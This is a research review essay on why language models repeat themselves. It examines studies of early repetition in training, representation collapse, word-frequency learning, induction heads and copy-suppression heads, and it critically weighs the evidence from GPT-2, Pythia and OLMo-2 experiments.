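The strength of these biases also depends on how the network is built and trained. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that simplicity bias depends above all on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) predicts that spectral bias will be stronger with smooth activation functions, small learning rates and optimizers close to plain gradient descent. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which should strengthen the bias, but training with Adam should weaken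 it, so the net effect is hard to predict from theory.

### Why the step to repetition is an analogy

Guan and Huang's central hypothesis is that simple repetitive patterns "may be such low-frequency components". They don't derive this, and it doesn't follow from the theorem about ReLU networks. That theorem concerns continuous inputs, which can be moved slightly to see how much the output changes. But a prefix is a list of separate tokens. There is no natural scale on which "whales" lies between "the" and "swam", so it is unclear what the frequency of a next-token rule would be.

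The network converts tokens into continuous vectors, but it learns these vectors during training, so a rule that varies rapidly across them at one checkpoint may vary slowly at another. Even with fixed continuous inputs, the order of learning depends on how the data are arranged. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape.

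Some other notions of simplicity suit text better. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), which treats spectral bias and simplicity bias as related but different effects, lists several studies of transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions. The output of such a function rarely changes when a single input token changes. But low sensitivity doesn't separate repetition from the alternatives. A copying rule might find the previous place where the current word occurred and output the word that followed it. Changing one earlier word in a 200-word prefix usually leaves that rule's output the same. Predicting "York" after "New" is at least as insensitive, and it often produces a word that is new to the text.

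A more promising reason to expect networks to learn repetition early is that it is common. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may simply favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, happens to make simple patterns common. Reusing words from the context is useful at many positions, including about half of those in Welleck and colleagues' Wikipedia articles, while a rule about when to introduce a particular new word applies at very few. In the two-weight model, the general tendency to repeat would have a large $\lambda$ and each exception a small one.

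This argument is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports an early bias towards repetition in transformers whose training data contained almost none. We therefore need experiments to find out whether repetition comes first in a language model.

### The GPT-2 training run

Guan and Huang trained GPT-2 base, the smallest GPT-2 model, with about 124 million weights. They started from random weights and made 100 passes over only 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from Wikitext-103. They used so little data because they wanted to follow repetition from underfitting to overfitting, and fitting the whole collection would have taken too long.

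At different points in training, they gave the model golden prefixes from the test set and checked whether its top prediction was repetitive and whether it was correct. They also had the model continue texts by greedy decoding and measured repetition in the output over windows of 8 to 512 tokens. In the golden-prefix test, a token counted as repetitive if it had occurred anywhere earlier in the sequence, as roughly half of the actual next tokens had.

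Early in training, about 90 per cent of the model's top predictions were repetitive, on both golden and generated prefixes. Only about half of the actual tokens were repetitive. So even if the model predicted a repeat at every position where the text actually repeated, it must also have predicted one at around four-fifths of the positions where people had written a new word.

Throughout training, the model's top prediction was almost always repetitive where the actual token was repetitive, but the model gradually predicted more new tokens where the actual token was new. Its accuracy also rose faster on repetitive tokens than on new ones, which Guan and Huang take as evidence that repetitive patterns are easier to learn.

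The validation loss began to rise at step 1,500. If the batch size was 16, as in Guan and Huang's other experiments, the model had by then seen the data about 24 times. Its top predictions were still far more repetitive than the human text, so early stopping would have left the excess repetition in place. Repetition in the generated text came closer to the human rate only by the end of the run, after about 6,000 steps, when the model had overfitted and its output no longer suited the prompt.

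Guan and Huang print three checkpoints' continuations of the same prompt. The prompt is the opening of an encyclopedia article about the actor Robert Boulter and mentions a role in the television series *The Bill*.

| Step | How the continuation begins | How it goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | "The first , and the" | Long runs of the marker for a line break, interrupted by a run of equals signs |
| 1,500 | "It was a new project in November 18th century" | A few sentences about a building, then "the building , the building" with small variations until the cut-off |
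| 6,000 | "She had begun in 1962 , was built a series" | Varied but confused text about songs, films, a war and a script |

At step 100, the model mostly repeats one very common token. At step 1,500, it writes recognisable sentences before falling into a loop. Guan and Huang interpret this to mean that the model can use longer-range patterns while the human-written prompt still guides it, but that repetition takes over once it has to continue its own text. They see this as a general tendency to repeat on unfamiliar input, which would link the learning bias to error accumulation.

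The final sample no longer loops, but Guan and Huang are generous in calling it fluent and free of repetition. "New York Times" appears three times, and "mid-old" appears twice in one sentence. They do acknowledge that the text is incoherent and point out, for example, that it refers to Boulter as "she" although the prompt says "he".

### From the small run to ordinary training

The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because a model can predict a repetitive token without copying anything. A model that ignored the prefix and always predicted the comma would do this. If commas make up 5 per cent of a text and are spread evenly, the first one appears after about 20 tokens on average. Every prediction after that counts as repetitive, which is 96 per cent of the positions in a 512-token sequence. The sample from step 100 looks much like the output of such a model.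 Guan and Huang describe the early model as copying input tokens, but the same curve would result if the model had learned little more than which tokens are common.

Word frequency may also explain part of the faster progress on repetitive tokens. Common words such as "the" are both more likely to be repetitive and easier to predict than rare names. To show that repetition itself makes a token easier to learn, the experiment would have to compare repetitive and new tokens of similar overall frequency.

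The curves also show only top predictions, which can be too repetitive even when the probabilities are right. A new token counts as non-repetitive whether or not it is correct. When the model predicts more new tokens late in training, it may have learned where people use new words, or it may be producing unsuitable words that it has memorised, as it often does in the sample from step 6,000.

Memorisation is a particular concern because the dataset has only 512,000 tokens, and the model has more than 200 weights for each of them. Guan and Huang describe training as fitting a function that maps each prefix to its next token. No such function exists for language in general. But in 1,000 sequences, almost every prefix longer than a few words occurs only once, so the model can reduce its training loss by memorising the one continuation it has seen. The validation loss started rising at step 1,500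 because memorisation had begun to outweigh useful learning. With more text, useful learning could have continued for much longer.

Large models often don't reach such a turning point. Biderman and colleagues note that Pythia, a family of open models built for research, went through its training text roughly once. A model that rarely sees the same text twice has little chance to overfit, and its training ends when the planned amount is done. For such models, the claim that training stops too early must mean that even the full planned training leaves many exceptions unlearned. The small run can't establish whether that is true.

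Guan and Huang also fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on the full Wikitext-103 training set of 201,632 sequences, which gives a better idea of what remains after ordinary training. They tested whether the model's top predictions repeated a token from a 64-token window. Their accuracy figures imply that about 49 per cent of the top predictions were repetitive, compared with 38 per cent of the actual tokens. Where the actual token was new, the model predicted a repeat 26 per cent of the time. The window is shorter than in the small run, which lowers all of these figures, but they are still far below the early rate of around 80 per cent. Most of the early excess seems to disappear with enough training, and the remaining gap is small enough that a calibrated model might also show it.

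### Less repetition without better predictions

Later work complicates the idea that repetition falls because the model learns the exceptions. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) further trained fully pretrained models on just 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, until the training loss was close to zero. The models became much less repetitive under greedy decoding. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the share of distinct tokens in the last 96 tokens of a long continuation rose from 17 to 60 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in the original human texts.

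Human judges rated TinyLlama's long continuations at least as good as the originals in 34 per cent of comparisons, up from 5 per cent before the extra training. Fewer than 2 per cent of the models' texts shared a passage of more than ten tokens with the training sequences, so the models were not simply reproducing memorised text. Overfitting therefore need not make text incoherent if the model has already learned the language well. Guan and Huang's final checkpoint probably produced confused text because it had been trained only on 1,000 short sequences.

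But the overfitted models got much worse at predicting human text. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on the evaluation texts rose from 13 to 103. If a model can repeat less while its probabilities get worse, a fall in repetition late in training is weak evidence that it has learned when people use new words. The same could have happened in the GPT-2 run after step 1,500, when repetition fell while the validation loss rose.

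*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined how overfitting changes a model's predictions. Overfitting TinyLlama cut the share of repeated two-token sequences in its output from 59 to 14 per cent. The original and overfitted models ranked different tokens first at 43 per cent of steps. Lowering the original model's temperature until it was as confident as the overfitted one left repetition at 60 per cent, as expected, because temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. Overfitting had reordered the candidates, often moving a less likely token to the top. Guan and Huang's curves would show such a reordering as progress even if the probabilities had become less accurate.

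### One small model and an unknown source

Guan and Huang tested only GPT-2 and note that their conclusions may not hold for much larger models. Vera Zúñiga points out that researchers have to train their own models to show what causes repetition, so their evidence usually comes from a few models and a single training recipe. Some evidence suggests that the early stage is not limited to tiny datasets. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that a harmful sensitivity to repeated names also emerged in two models trained on ordinary web text.

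Guan and Huang also say they do not identify the source of the learning bias. They name three possible factors: the transformer architecture, the maximum-likelihood loss, and the practice of generating one token at a time from the model's own output. The last can't explain the excess repetition on golden prefixes, where the model doesn't continue its own text. The architecture may contribute, since attention makes copying easy, but Guan and Huang mention that recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and need not use attention, also tend to repeat. The loss penalises excess repetition on average, so it could be responsible only in combination with something that slows the learning of exceptions.

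Their list omits another candidate, the optimizer. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam and similar methods can give rare tokens less probability than their frequency warrants. At most training steps a rare token is absent, and the loss pushes its probability down slightly. When the token appears, the loss pushes it up strongly. Under plain gradient descent, the pushes balance when the probability matches the token's frequency. Adam divides each push by a running average of recent pushes, which is largest just after the token has appeared. This shrinks the upward push more than the many small downward ones.

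The size of the effect depends on $\beta_2$, the setting that controls how quickly the running average fades. A token that occurs once in Guan and Huang's 1,000 sequences would appear about every 62 steps. If it appeared at regular intervals of that length, Kar's formula for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, would give it 98 per cent of its correct probability when $\beta_2$ is 0.999, but only 41 per cent when $\beta_2$ is 0.95. The missing probability goes to more common tokens, which are more likely to be in the context already.

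This could make a model more repetitive, but probably not by much on average. Every batch contains repeated words, so the imbalance that affects rare tokens would not affect a general bonus for words in the context. Training could therefore still correct the average. But some rare new words would still get too little probability, and a repeated word could become the top prediction instead.

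## Repetitive output in the first phase of training

Ordinary text is full of repeated and very common words, so the GPT-2 run can't show whether the early repetition came from the text or from the way transformers learn. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu trained small transformers on artificial tasks, where they controlled how much repetition the data contained and knew the correct answer at every position. The models still went through an early phase of highly repetitive output, which faded as they learned which earlier tokens to attend to.

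### The moving-window sum

In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and has to output 16 numbers. The first output copies the first input. Every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17, which means the remainder after division by 17:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2$$

A shortened example with four inputs looks like this:

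| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Correct output | 5 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The third output is 6 because 9 + 14 = 23, and the fourth is 0 because 14 + 3 = 17.

The transformer has one layer, with a single attention head followed by a small feed-forward network (MLP). Its attention is linear, meaning it omits the usual softmax, because earlier work had suggested that the softmax itself can slow learning. Gopalani and Hu trained the model by maximum likelihood on 256 newly generated sequences at every step, so memorisation, which complicates the GPT-2 run, plays no part.

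The loss soon levels off almost completely for a long stretch, called the loss plateau, then drops suddenly as the model solves the task. During the plateau, the model already copies the first number correctly. Models also learn partial solutions to other tasks first. In multi-digit addition, the model starts by learning the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When it has to rearrange a list, it first outputs the right numbers in the wrong order.

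Gopalani and Hu define the repetition frequency as the fraction of neighbouring output pairs that match, out of 15 pairs for a sequence of 16 outputs. The sequence "5, 8, 8, 8" has two matching pairs out of three, so its repetition frequency is 0.67. This measure is narrower than Guan and Huang's because it counts only immediate repeats. Neighbouring correct answers match only if the inputs two places apart are equal, so their expected repetition frequency is about 0.06.

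The untrained model's repetition frequency is low. It rises to about 0.8 within roughly 50 training steps, then falls as the attention improves. Gopalani and Hu conclude that gradient-based training itself creates the bias. They found the same pattern with softmax attention, with more layers and heads, and with plain stochastic gradient descent in place of Adam. Adam's tendency to underestimate rare tokens can't be the only source of early repetition, because the effect also occurs without Adam, in a task where no number is rare.

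### Why similar internal states give the same output

At each position, the network represents what it has computed so far as a vector, the hidden state. Gopalani and Hu compared the hidden states $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ at different output positions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_j\rVert}$$

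This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average, excluding the first position, which the model already gets right, rises to about 0.95 early in training. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse.

The network normalises the hidden state before computing the logits, so the state's length does not affect them. Two hidden states that point in exactly the same direction therefore give the same logits. At a similarity of 0.95, the vectors are about 18 degrees apart, so their top predictions can occasionally differ when two tokens have nearly equal logits.

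The hidden states at different positions remain distinct before the attention layer and collapse after it. One likely contributor is that a head with no useful pattern spreads its attention widely. If it weights all tokens so far equally, its output at position 21 is an average of 21 tokens, 20 of which also enter the average at position 20. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses this averaging in much deeper networks. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that each attention layer makes the positions more alike, and that subtracting the plain average from the attention weights removes this effect. However, averaging alone can't explain why those networks are already close to collapse before training, while Gopalani and Hu's collapse only after some training steps.

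A fully collapsed network gives the same probabilities at every position. Wang and colleagues show that such a network does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data. Gopalani and Hu don't work out what this implies for the moving-window sum. From the second output on, 16 of the 256 possible input pairs give 0, and 15 give each of the other numbers. A model that had learned only these frequencies would give 0 a probability of 6.25 per cent and every other number 5.86 per cent. Greedy decoding would then write 0 at every position after the first, giving a repetition frequency of 0.93. Sampling from the same probabilities would give about 0.06, the same as in the correct answers.

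The repetition frequency of 0.8 comes from greedy decoding, so a model could produce it even if its probabilities were right on average but it couldn't yet tell one position from another. Because 0 is only slightly more probable than the other numbers, a real network could easily predict a different number, but its output would be just as repetitive. The experiment clearly shows that the top predictions are repetitive, but it doesn't show that the model assigns too much probability to repetition.

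### Changing the attention during training

Once the model has solved the task, each output attends only to the one or two inputs it depends on. Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of total absolute attention that falls on these correct positions. It rises from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, more gradually than accuracy. Between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changes, this share increases while repetition and collapse decline.

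To test whether attention causes these changes, they multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions by a constant $c$, starting at different points in training. In separate runs, they fixed some of the model's weights at their values from a fully trained model and trained the rest from scratch.

| Intervention | Collapse and repetition | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10 from the start | Similarity peaks briefly at about 0.6, with less repetition | Faster |
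| c = 10 from step 25, 50 or 75 | Similarity drops at once, and repetition falls | Faster |
| c = 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Both last longer | Slower |
| Trained embeddings and the weights that decide where to attend | Similarity reaches about 0.45, with no significant repetition | No plateau |
| Trained embeddings and all attention weights | Similarity reaches about 0.15, with no significant repetition | No plateau, slightly faster still |
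| Trained MLP weights | Much as in normal training | Plateau remains |
| Trained embeddings and output layer | Much as in normal training | Plateau remains |

The MLP result rules out arithmetic as the main obstacle. A network with a trained MLP but untrained attention still gets stuck, whereas if the network is given the right attention, the rest of it quickly learns to add modulo 17.

Later work supports the role of attention. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a different task, in which each output depends on three of 16 earlier bits. In normal training, the loss went through long plateaus and sudden drops. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. They also tested saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models, copying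 the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a given task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing ability.

These interventions are good evidence that slow attention learning prolongs the repetitive phase, but weaker evidence about why the model's early errors are repetitive rather than varied. Supplying the correct attention solves most of the task, so it would remove almost any kind of early error. The frequency calculation offers a simple explanation in which the model assigns the same probabilities at every position, so greedy decoding picks the same token each time.

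Collapse may also be a side effect that does little to delay learning. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that sends errors back through fixed random connections. In one synthetic task, ordinary training stayed near a constant prediction for about as long as the other method but without full collapse, so the length of that plateau didn't depend on collapse.

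Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn, but other theoretical work gives partial answers:

- *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer and finds that the weights outside the attention scores organise first. The attention weights become the main focus of training only when those other updates subside.
- *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that a model relying on overall frequencies or overly short contexts sits close to a point where the loss has no slope. Gradient descent moves slowly there.
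- *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) finds that models take longer to learn to attend to a few relevant tokens when sequences are longer and the data more diverse.

All three results concern simplified models or artificial data, and none of them derives the repetition bias itself.

### Training data with almost no repetition, and with nothing else

Perhaps the model learns the few repeats in its training data and produces them too often. To test this, Gopalani and Hu used prefix sums, where each output is the running total of the inputs modulo 17. For example, the inputs 5, 9, 14 and 3 give the outputs 5, 14, 11 and 14. Every input is between 1 and 16, so each output differs from the one before it.

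A model trained on this task doesn't develop many immediate repeats, but its early outputs use only a few different numbers. Gopalani and Hu measured this by the entropy of each output sequence:

$$H = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{1}{p_v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of outputs equal to the number $v$. Sixteen different outputs have an entropy of 2.77, while 16 that alternate between two numbers have an entropy of 0.69. Early in training, the entropy of the model's output fell far below that of the correct answers, and the average cosine similarity reached 0.8.

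The training data therefore affect the form of the repetition, but a model can become repetitive even if the data contain no immediate repeats. Greedy decoding could again turn a slight preference into a strong pattern. Suppose a model has learned only that the next number differs from the last one, and otherwise gives all numbers nearly equal probability. It would alternate between the two numbers with the highest scores.

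In the opposite test, every correct output equals the first input, so the inputs 5, 9, 14 and 3 should give 5, 5, 5 and 5. The loss falls without a plateau, although the accuracy briefly stalls. One training step raises the average similarity of the hidden states to about 0.5. Soon after, more than 90 per cent of the outputs match the first output in their sequence, even when that first output is wrong. The loss also has no plateau in two variants, in which the repeated number increases by one after every eight or every four positions.

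Gopalani and Hu infer that repetitive sequences are easier for a transformer to learn, and that this is probably why repetition comes first. The result supports Guan and Huang's premise that repetition is a simple pattern. However, the repetitive task also differs from the moving-window sum in other ways. It requires no arithmetic, and every output can use the same input, whereas each output of the moving-window sum needs a different pair of inputs.

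In the copying task, the model has to reproduce 16 random numbers in order, so the correct output isn't especially repetitive, yet the plateau is very brief. The plateau is also much shorter for reversing the list than for the moving-window sum. Repetition and collapse still occur in both copying and reversing, but more weakly. Whether a task is easy seems to depend on the attention and computation it requires, and repetitive output is only one of several easy cases.

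A model can write the same number everywhere without using the prefix, but to copy a particular earlier token it must attend to the right place. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models could continue a number sequence that had started to repeat. This ability appeared abruptly and at different times in different training runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. The heads involved had at first spread their attention almost evenly. An early tendency to repeat one token is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to copy from its context.

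### Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2

Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same phase in language models trained on ordinary text. They gave Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters 100 school science questions and had each model generate eight tokens per question. The cosine similarity between the hidden states for these tokens averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 in the untrained models and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. For many prompts, greedy decoding only repeated one token, such as a line break. Guan and Huang's GPT-2 produced similar text at step 100.

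Greedy decoding can't be the main cause of the collapse, because the similarity between hidden states hardly changed when the models sampled at random. Greedy decoding could still contribute, since each generated token becomes part of the next input and repeated tokens could make the hidden states more alike.

OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, its earliest public checkpoint. By the next checkpoint, at step 600, the similarity had fallen to about 0.43.

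Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found an early collapse in both model families with a different measure. They took the last token's hidden state from each of thousands of texts and estimated how many directions these states spread over. The number fell rapidly while the learning rate was still rising, then grew for a long time. Their sample of OLMo-2 7B's text at step 1,000 is still repetitive and unrelated to the prompt, although Gopalani and Hu's similarity measure had already dropped by step 600. If that sample is typical, repetitive output lasts longer than the strongest collapse.

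To explain the changes, they analysed a simple linear model trained with cross-entropy, which learns frequent tokens before rare ones. This is consistent with the early line breaks, since a line break is one of the most common tokens in text. But the early collapse doesn't require unequal frequencies, because it also occurred in a version of their model with equally common tokens and in the moving-window sum, where all numbers are about equally common.

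Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, repeated this kind of measurement on eight artificial tasks and six model sizes, as well as on three Pythia models. In the artificial tasks, the hidden states collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, most strongly in the layers near the output. They spread out again before the models learned the harder tasks, such as multiplication. But the models learned to copy five tokens by steps 400 to 700, during the collapse. A model with low-dimensional hidden states therefore doesn't have to repeat one token, because the states may lie along very few directions and still differ enough to produce the right answers.

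None of these language-model studies reports a repetition rate at each checkpoint. They measure collapse carefully but only give examples of repetitive text, so the link between collapse and repetition is better established in the artificial tasks than in natural language.

### Can such an early bias explain a finished model?

The timing makes a direct connection unlikely. Li and colleagues used the OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from step 920,000. The similarity had already fallen to 0.43 by step 600, less than 0.07 per cent of the way to that checkpoint. Even the most cautious early stopping wouldn't end training in the first thousandth of the planned run.

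Finished models still repeat themselves often under greedy decoding. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave fully trained Pythia models the first 50 characters of human-written sentences and let them continue for up to 300 tokens. Cycles of more than one token that occurred at least twice appeared in 98.9 per cent of continuations from the 70-million-parameter model, 82.5 per cent from the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 83.1 per cent from the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

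The form of repetition had also changed. In the two larger models, the repeated passage was typically about 25 tokens long, roughly a sentence. To reproduce a sentence, a model has to make a different prediction at each position, which a network with identical hidden states can't do. The smallest model tended to produce very short cycles, closer to the early pattern, but even these contained more than one token. The loops of a finished model must therefore rely on mechanisms that develop after the initial collapse, or at least survive it.

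A weaker connection is still possible, because a language model learns many patterns and its overall loss can keep falling while it remains on a plateau for one of them. Baherwani and colleagues found that a language model acquires individual abilities at very different times, or not at all. A similar plateau occurs when models learn facts about people. According to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), answers to questions with the same wording are more concentrated on a few outputs during this plateau than after it, because the model still relies on the wording and makes little use of the person's name.

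A finished model could default to common or recently used words in the same way wherever it hasn't learned what should come next. The early bias would then be an extreme case of a problem that recurs throughout training. This version of the learning-bias account doesn't require the initial collapse to have any lasting effect, but it predicts that excess repetition will be concentrated where the correct continuation is hard to learn. Gopalani and Hu's experiments don't test that prediction, because their models eventually solve the task and stop repeating.

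## The order in which word frequency, copying and the suppression of copying are learned

Guan and Huang's early model may have looked repetitive only because it favored common words, which are usually in the context already. A copying model, by contrast, raises a word's probability when that word has already occurred, and the learning-bias account depends on such copying. The evidence suggests that models learn word frequency first, then copying, and then when not to copy.

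### Word frequency comes first

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed about 1,400 checkpoints from GPT-2 models, Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They recorded the probability each checkpoint assigned to each of about 78,000 words in natural sentences. They then tested how well three simple quantities explained these probabilities: the word's overall frequency, its probability given the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the context.

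In the first phase, the influence of overall frequency rises steeply from about zero, while that of 5-gram probability does not rise. The three quantities together explain between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in a model's log-probabilities at the peak of this phase. In the second phase, the influence of frequency falls and that of 5-gram probability rises. In the third, these changes slow. All the models went through the same phases, though at different steps.

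Earlier studies had found parts of this pattern. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2022) was one of the studies that linked early predictions to n-gram frequencies. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) compared Pythia's predictions with those of models based only on the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Mamba and RWKV also pass through the frequency phase, so early repetition of common words doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

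A model in this phase can underestimate repetition overall even when its top predictions are extremely repetitive. Suppose that very common words, which are always in the window, make up 40 per cent of all next words. Topic words that the text has already used, such as "whales", make up another 10 per cent in this text but only 1 per cent in the language as a whole. People then repeat 50 per cent of the time. A model that has learned only overall frequencies has a repetition mass of 0.41, below the human rate of 0.50, even though its top prediction at every position is "the", which is always a repeat.

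The same example shows why the model might learn to copy next. The gradient for the repetition bonus $b$ is 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09, so gradient descent raises the bonus. A frequency-only model gives too little probability to topical words that have just occurred, and copying corrects this.

Word frequency still affects models' predictions late in training. Michaelov and colleagues report that models give common words more probability than their 5-gram probability warrants, and that this effect is stronger in small models. Some of this over-prediction, as they call it, may be justified, because most five-word sequences are rare and counts of them are a poor estimate of the true probability. Even a perfect model might therefore appear to rely on word frequency.

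Their analysis also can't show when copying begins, because they tested words in single sentences, which are usually too short for much repetition. The influence of similarity in meaning also rises during the first phase. Some of that rise could be early copying, because a word that has already occurred in a sentence is bound to resemble its context.

### A control for word frequency

Changing one word in a passage would show whether a model predicts a repeated word by copying or from word frequency alone. Researchers could take a passage that mentions whales, record the probability of "whales" at some later position, then replace the earlier "whales" with "dolphins" and record the probability again. It falls if the model copies and stays the same if the model uses only word frequency. Since any edit can disturb a prediction, a second version should change an unrelated word instead, for comparison.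 Running this test at each checkpoint would show when copying starts and how much it contributes to the prediction.

In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) ran a test of this kind on small transformers that predict the notes of folk tunes. A model with access to the previous 336 tokens had a 71 per cent lower loss than one with access to only six. Most of this gain came from passages that had already occurred in the tune. The gain disappeared when Fathi overwrote the earlier occurrence, but not when an equal amount of damage was done elsewhere in the context, so the long-context model was copying. But folk tunes with their repeats written out contain far more exact repetition than prose, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models.

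### How induction heads form

The best-understood copying mechanism in language models is the induction head, which raises the probability of B after a sequence A B … A. Suppose "Moby Dick" appears in a text and "Moby" appears again later. At the first mention, a previous-token head in an early layer records in the vector at "Dick" that the token before it was "Moby". At the second "Moby", an induction head in a later layer matches the current token to this record, attends to "Dick" and raises its logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this two-step mechanism.

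An induction head copies only what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it is more selective than a head that raises the probability of any word it attends to. This normally takes at least two layers of attention. Earlier studies found that induction heads emerge only after models have learned which word pairs are common in the training text.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, detect induction heads with a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. They measure the attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Word frequency and familiar word pairs don't help predict random tokens, so this test also separates copying from frequency.

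They trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different settings and added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The following formula fits the number of training steps $U$ after which induction heads begin to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

$B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives a start at about step 400 of 143,000, or 0.3 per cent of the way through training.

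The formula implies that induction heads would take more than 4,000 steps to form in Guan and Huang's small GPT-2 run, given sequences of 512 tokens and an assumed batch size of 16. The validation loss began to rise at step 1,500, and the model's top predictions were most repetitive well before then. The estimate is rough because the formula comes from models that saw each text once, while Guan and Huang's model saw the same 1,000 sequences 100 times. Still, it suggests that induction heads didn't cause the early peak of repetition. Word frequency is a more likely cause, possibly together with some simpler form of copying.

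Induction heads also form only if the training text makes them useful. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two numbers, frequency of repetition and reliability, which they illustrate with the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. Four of its ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency of repetition is 0.4. Reliability is the share of those four tokens that are followed by the same token as before. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence, so the reliability is 0.5.

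Sixty small models were trained on artificial text to find out how much repetition induction heads need in order to form. The text varied in frequency, meaning the share of tokens that had occurred before, and in reliability, meaning how often such a token was followed by the same token as before. Induction heads failed to form when either was too low. According to a boundary fitted to the results, reliability must be about 20 per cent if half of all tokens have occurred before, and about 37 per cent if only a tenth have. Reliability mattered more than frequency, and at a reliability of 10 per cent no induction heads formed, however common repetition was.

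In training on natural text, raising the share of passages that contained a repeated word pair made induction heads stronger but didn't make them appear earlier. When only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair, none formed.

Models learn to copy because copying is often right, and they learn it early in training. They learn word frequency and common word pairs even earlier, although a simple reading of the learning-bias account would suggest that copying comes first.

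### Heads that suppress copying

A model that has learned to reuse recent words may also copy wrongly, for example by predicting "love" again after "All's fair in love and". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes an attention head near the end of GPT-2 Small that counteracts such predictions. When earlier layers predict "love", the head attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, including "war". In one of the paper's examples from web text, a sentence about "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head suppresses the prediction of a second "Adobe".

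McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model and of a model without the head's direct effect. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The same head also suppressed the continuation of repeated random sequences more strongly than any other head, so it counteracts induction heads as well.

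Suppression can improve a model's probabilities without changing its top predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression head reduces overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a similar head in a small model that sorts lists. Removing it slightly raised the loss but left the accuracy unchanged. Curves like Guan and Huang's, which show only top predictions, could therefore leave out part of what a model learns about when not to copy.

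It is less clear why suppressing heads form. McDougall and colleagues consider several explanations, one of which is that some heads might learn early in training to copy earlier words indiscriminately, because most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Other heads might then form to correct the excess copying. They suggested checking training checkpoints to see whether suppressing heads form at the same time as copying heads.

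### A test with two names

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin followed copying and suppressing heads through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", although "John" has occurred twice and "Mary" only once. An answer counts as correct if "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

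Unlike Guan and Huang's curves, the task controls for word frequency. Each pair of names appears in both roles, so a preference for the more common name cancels out across the prompts.

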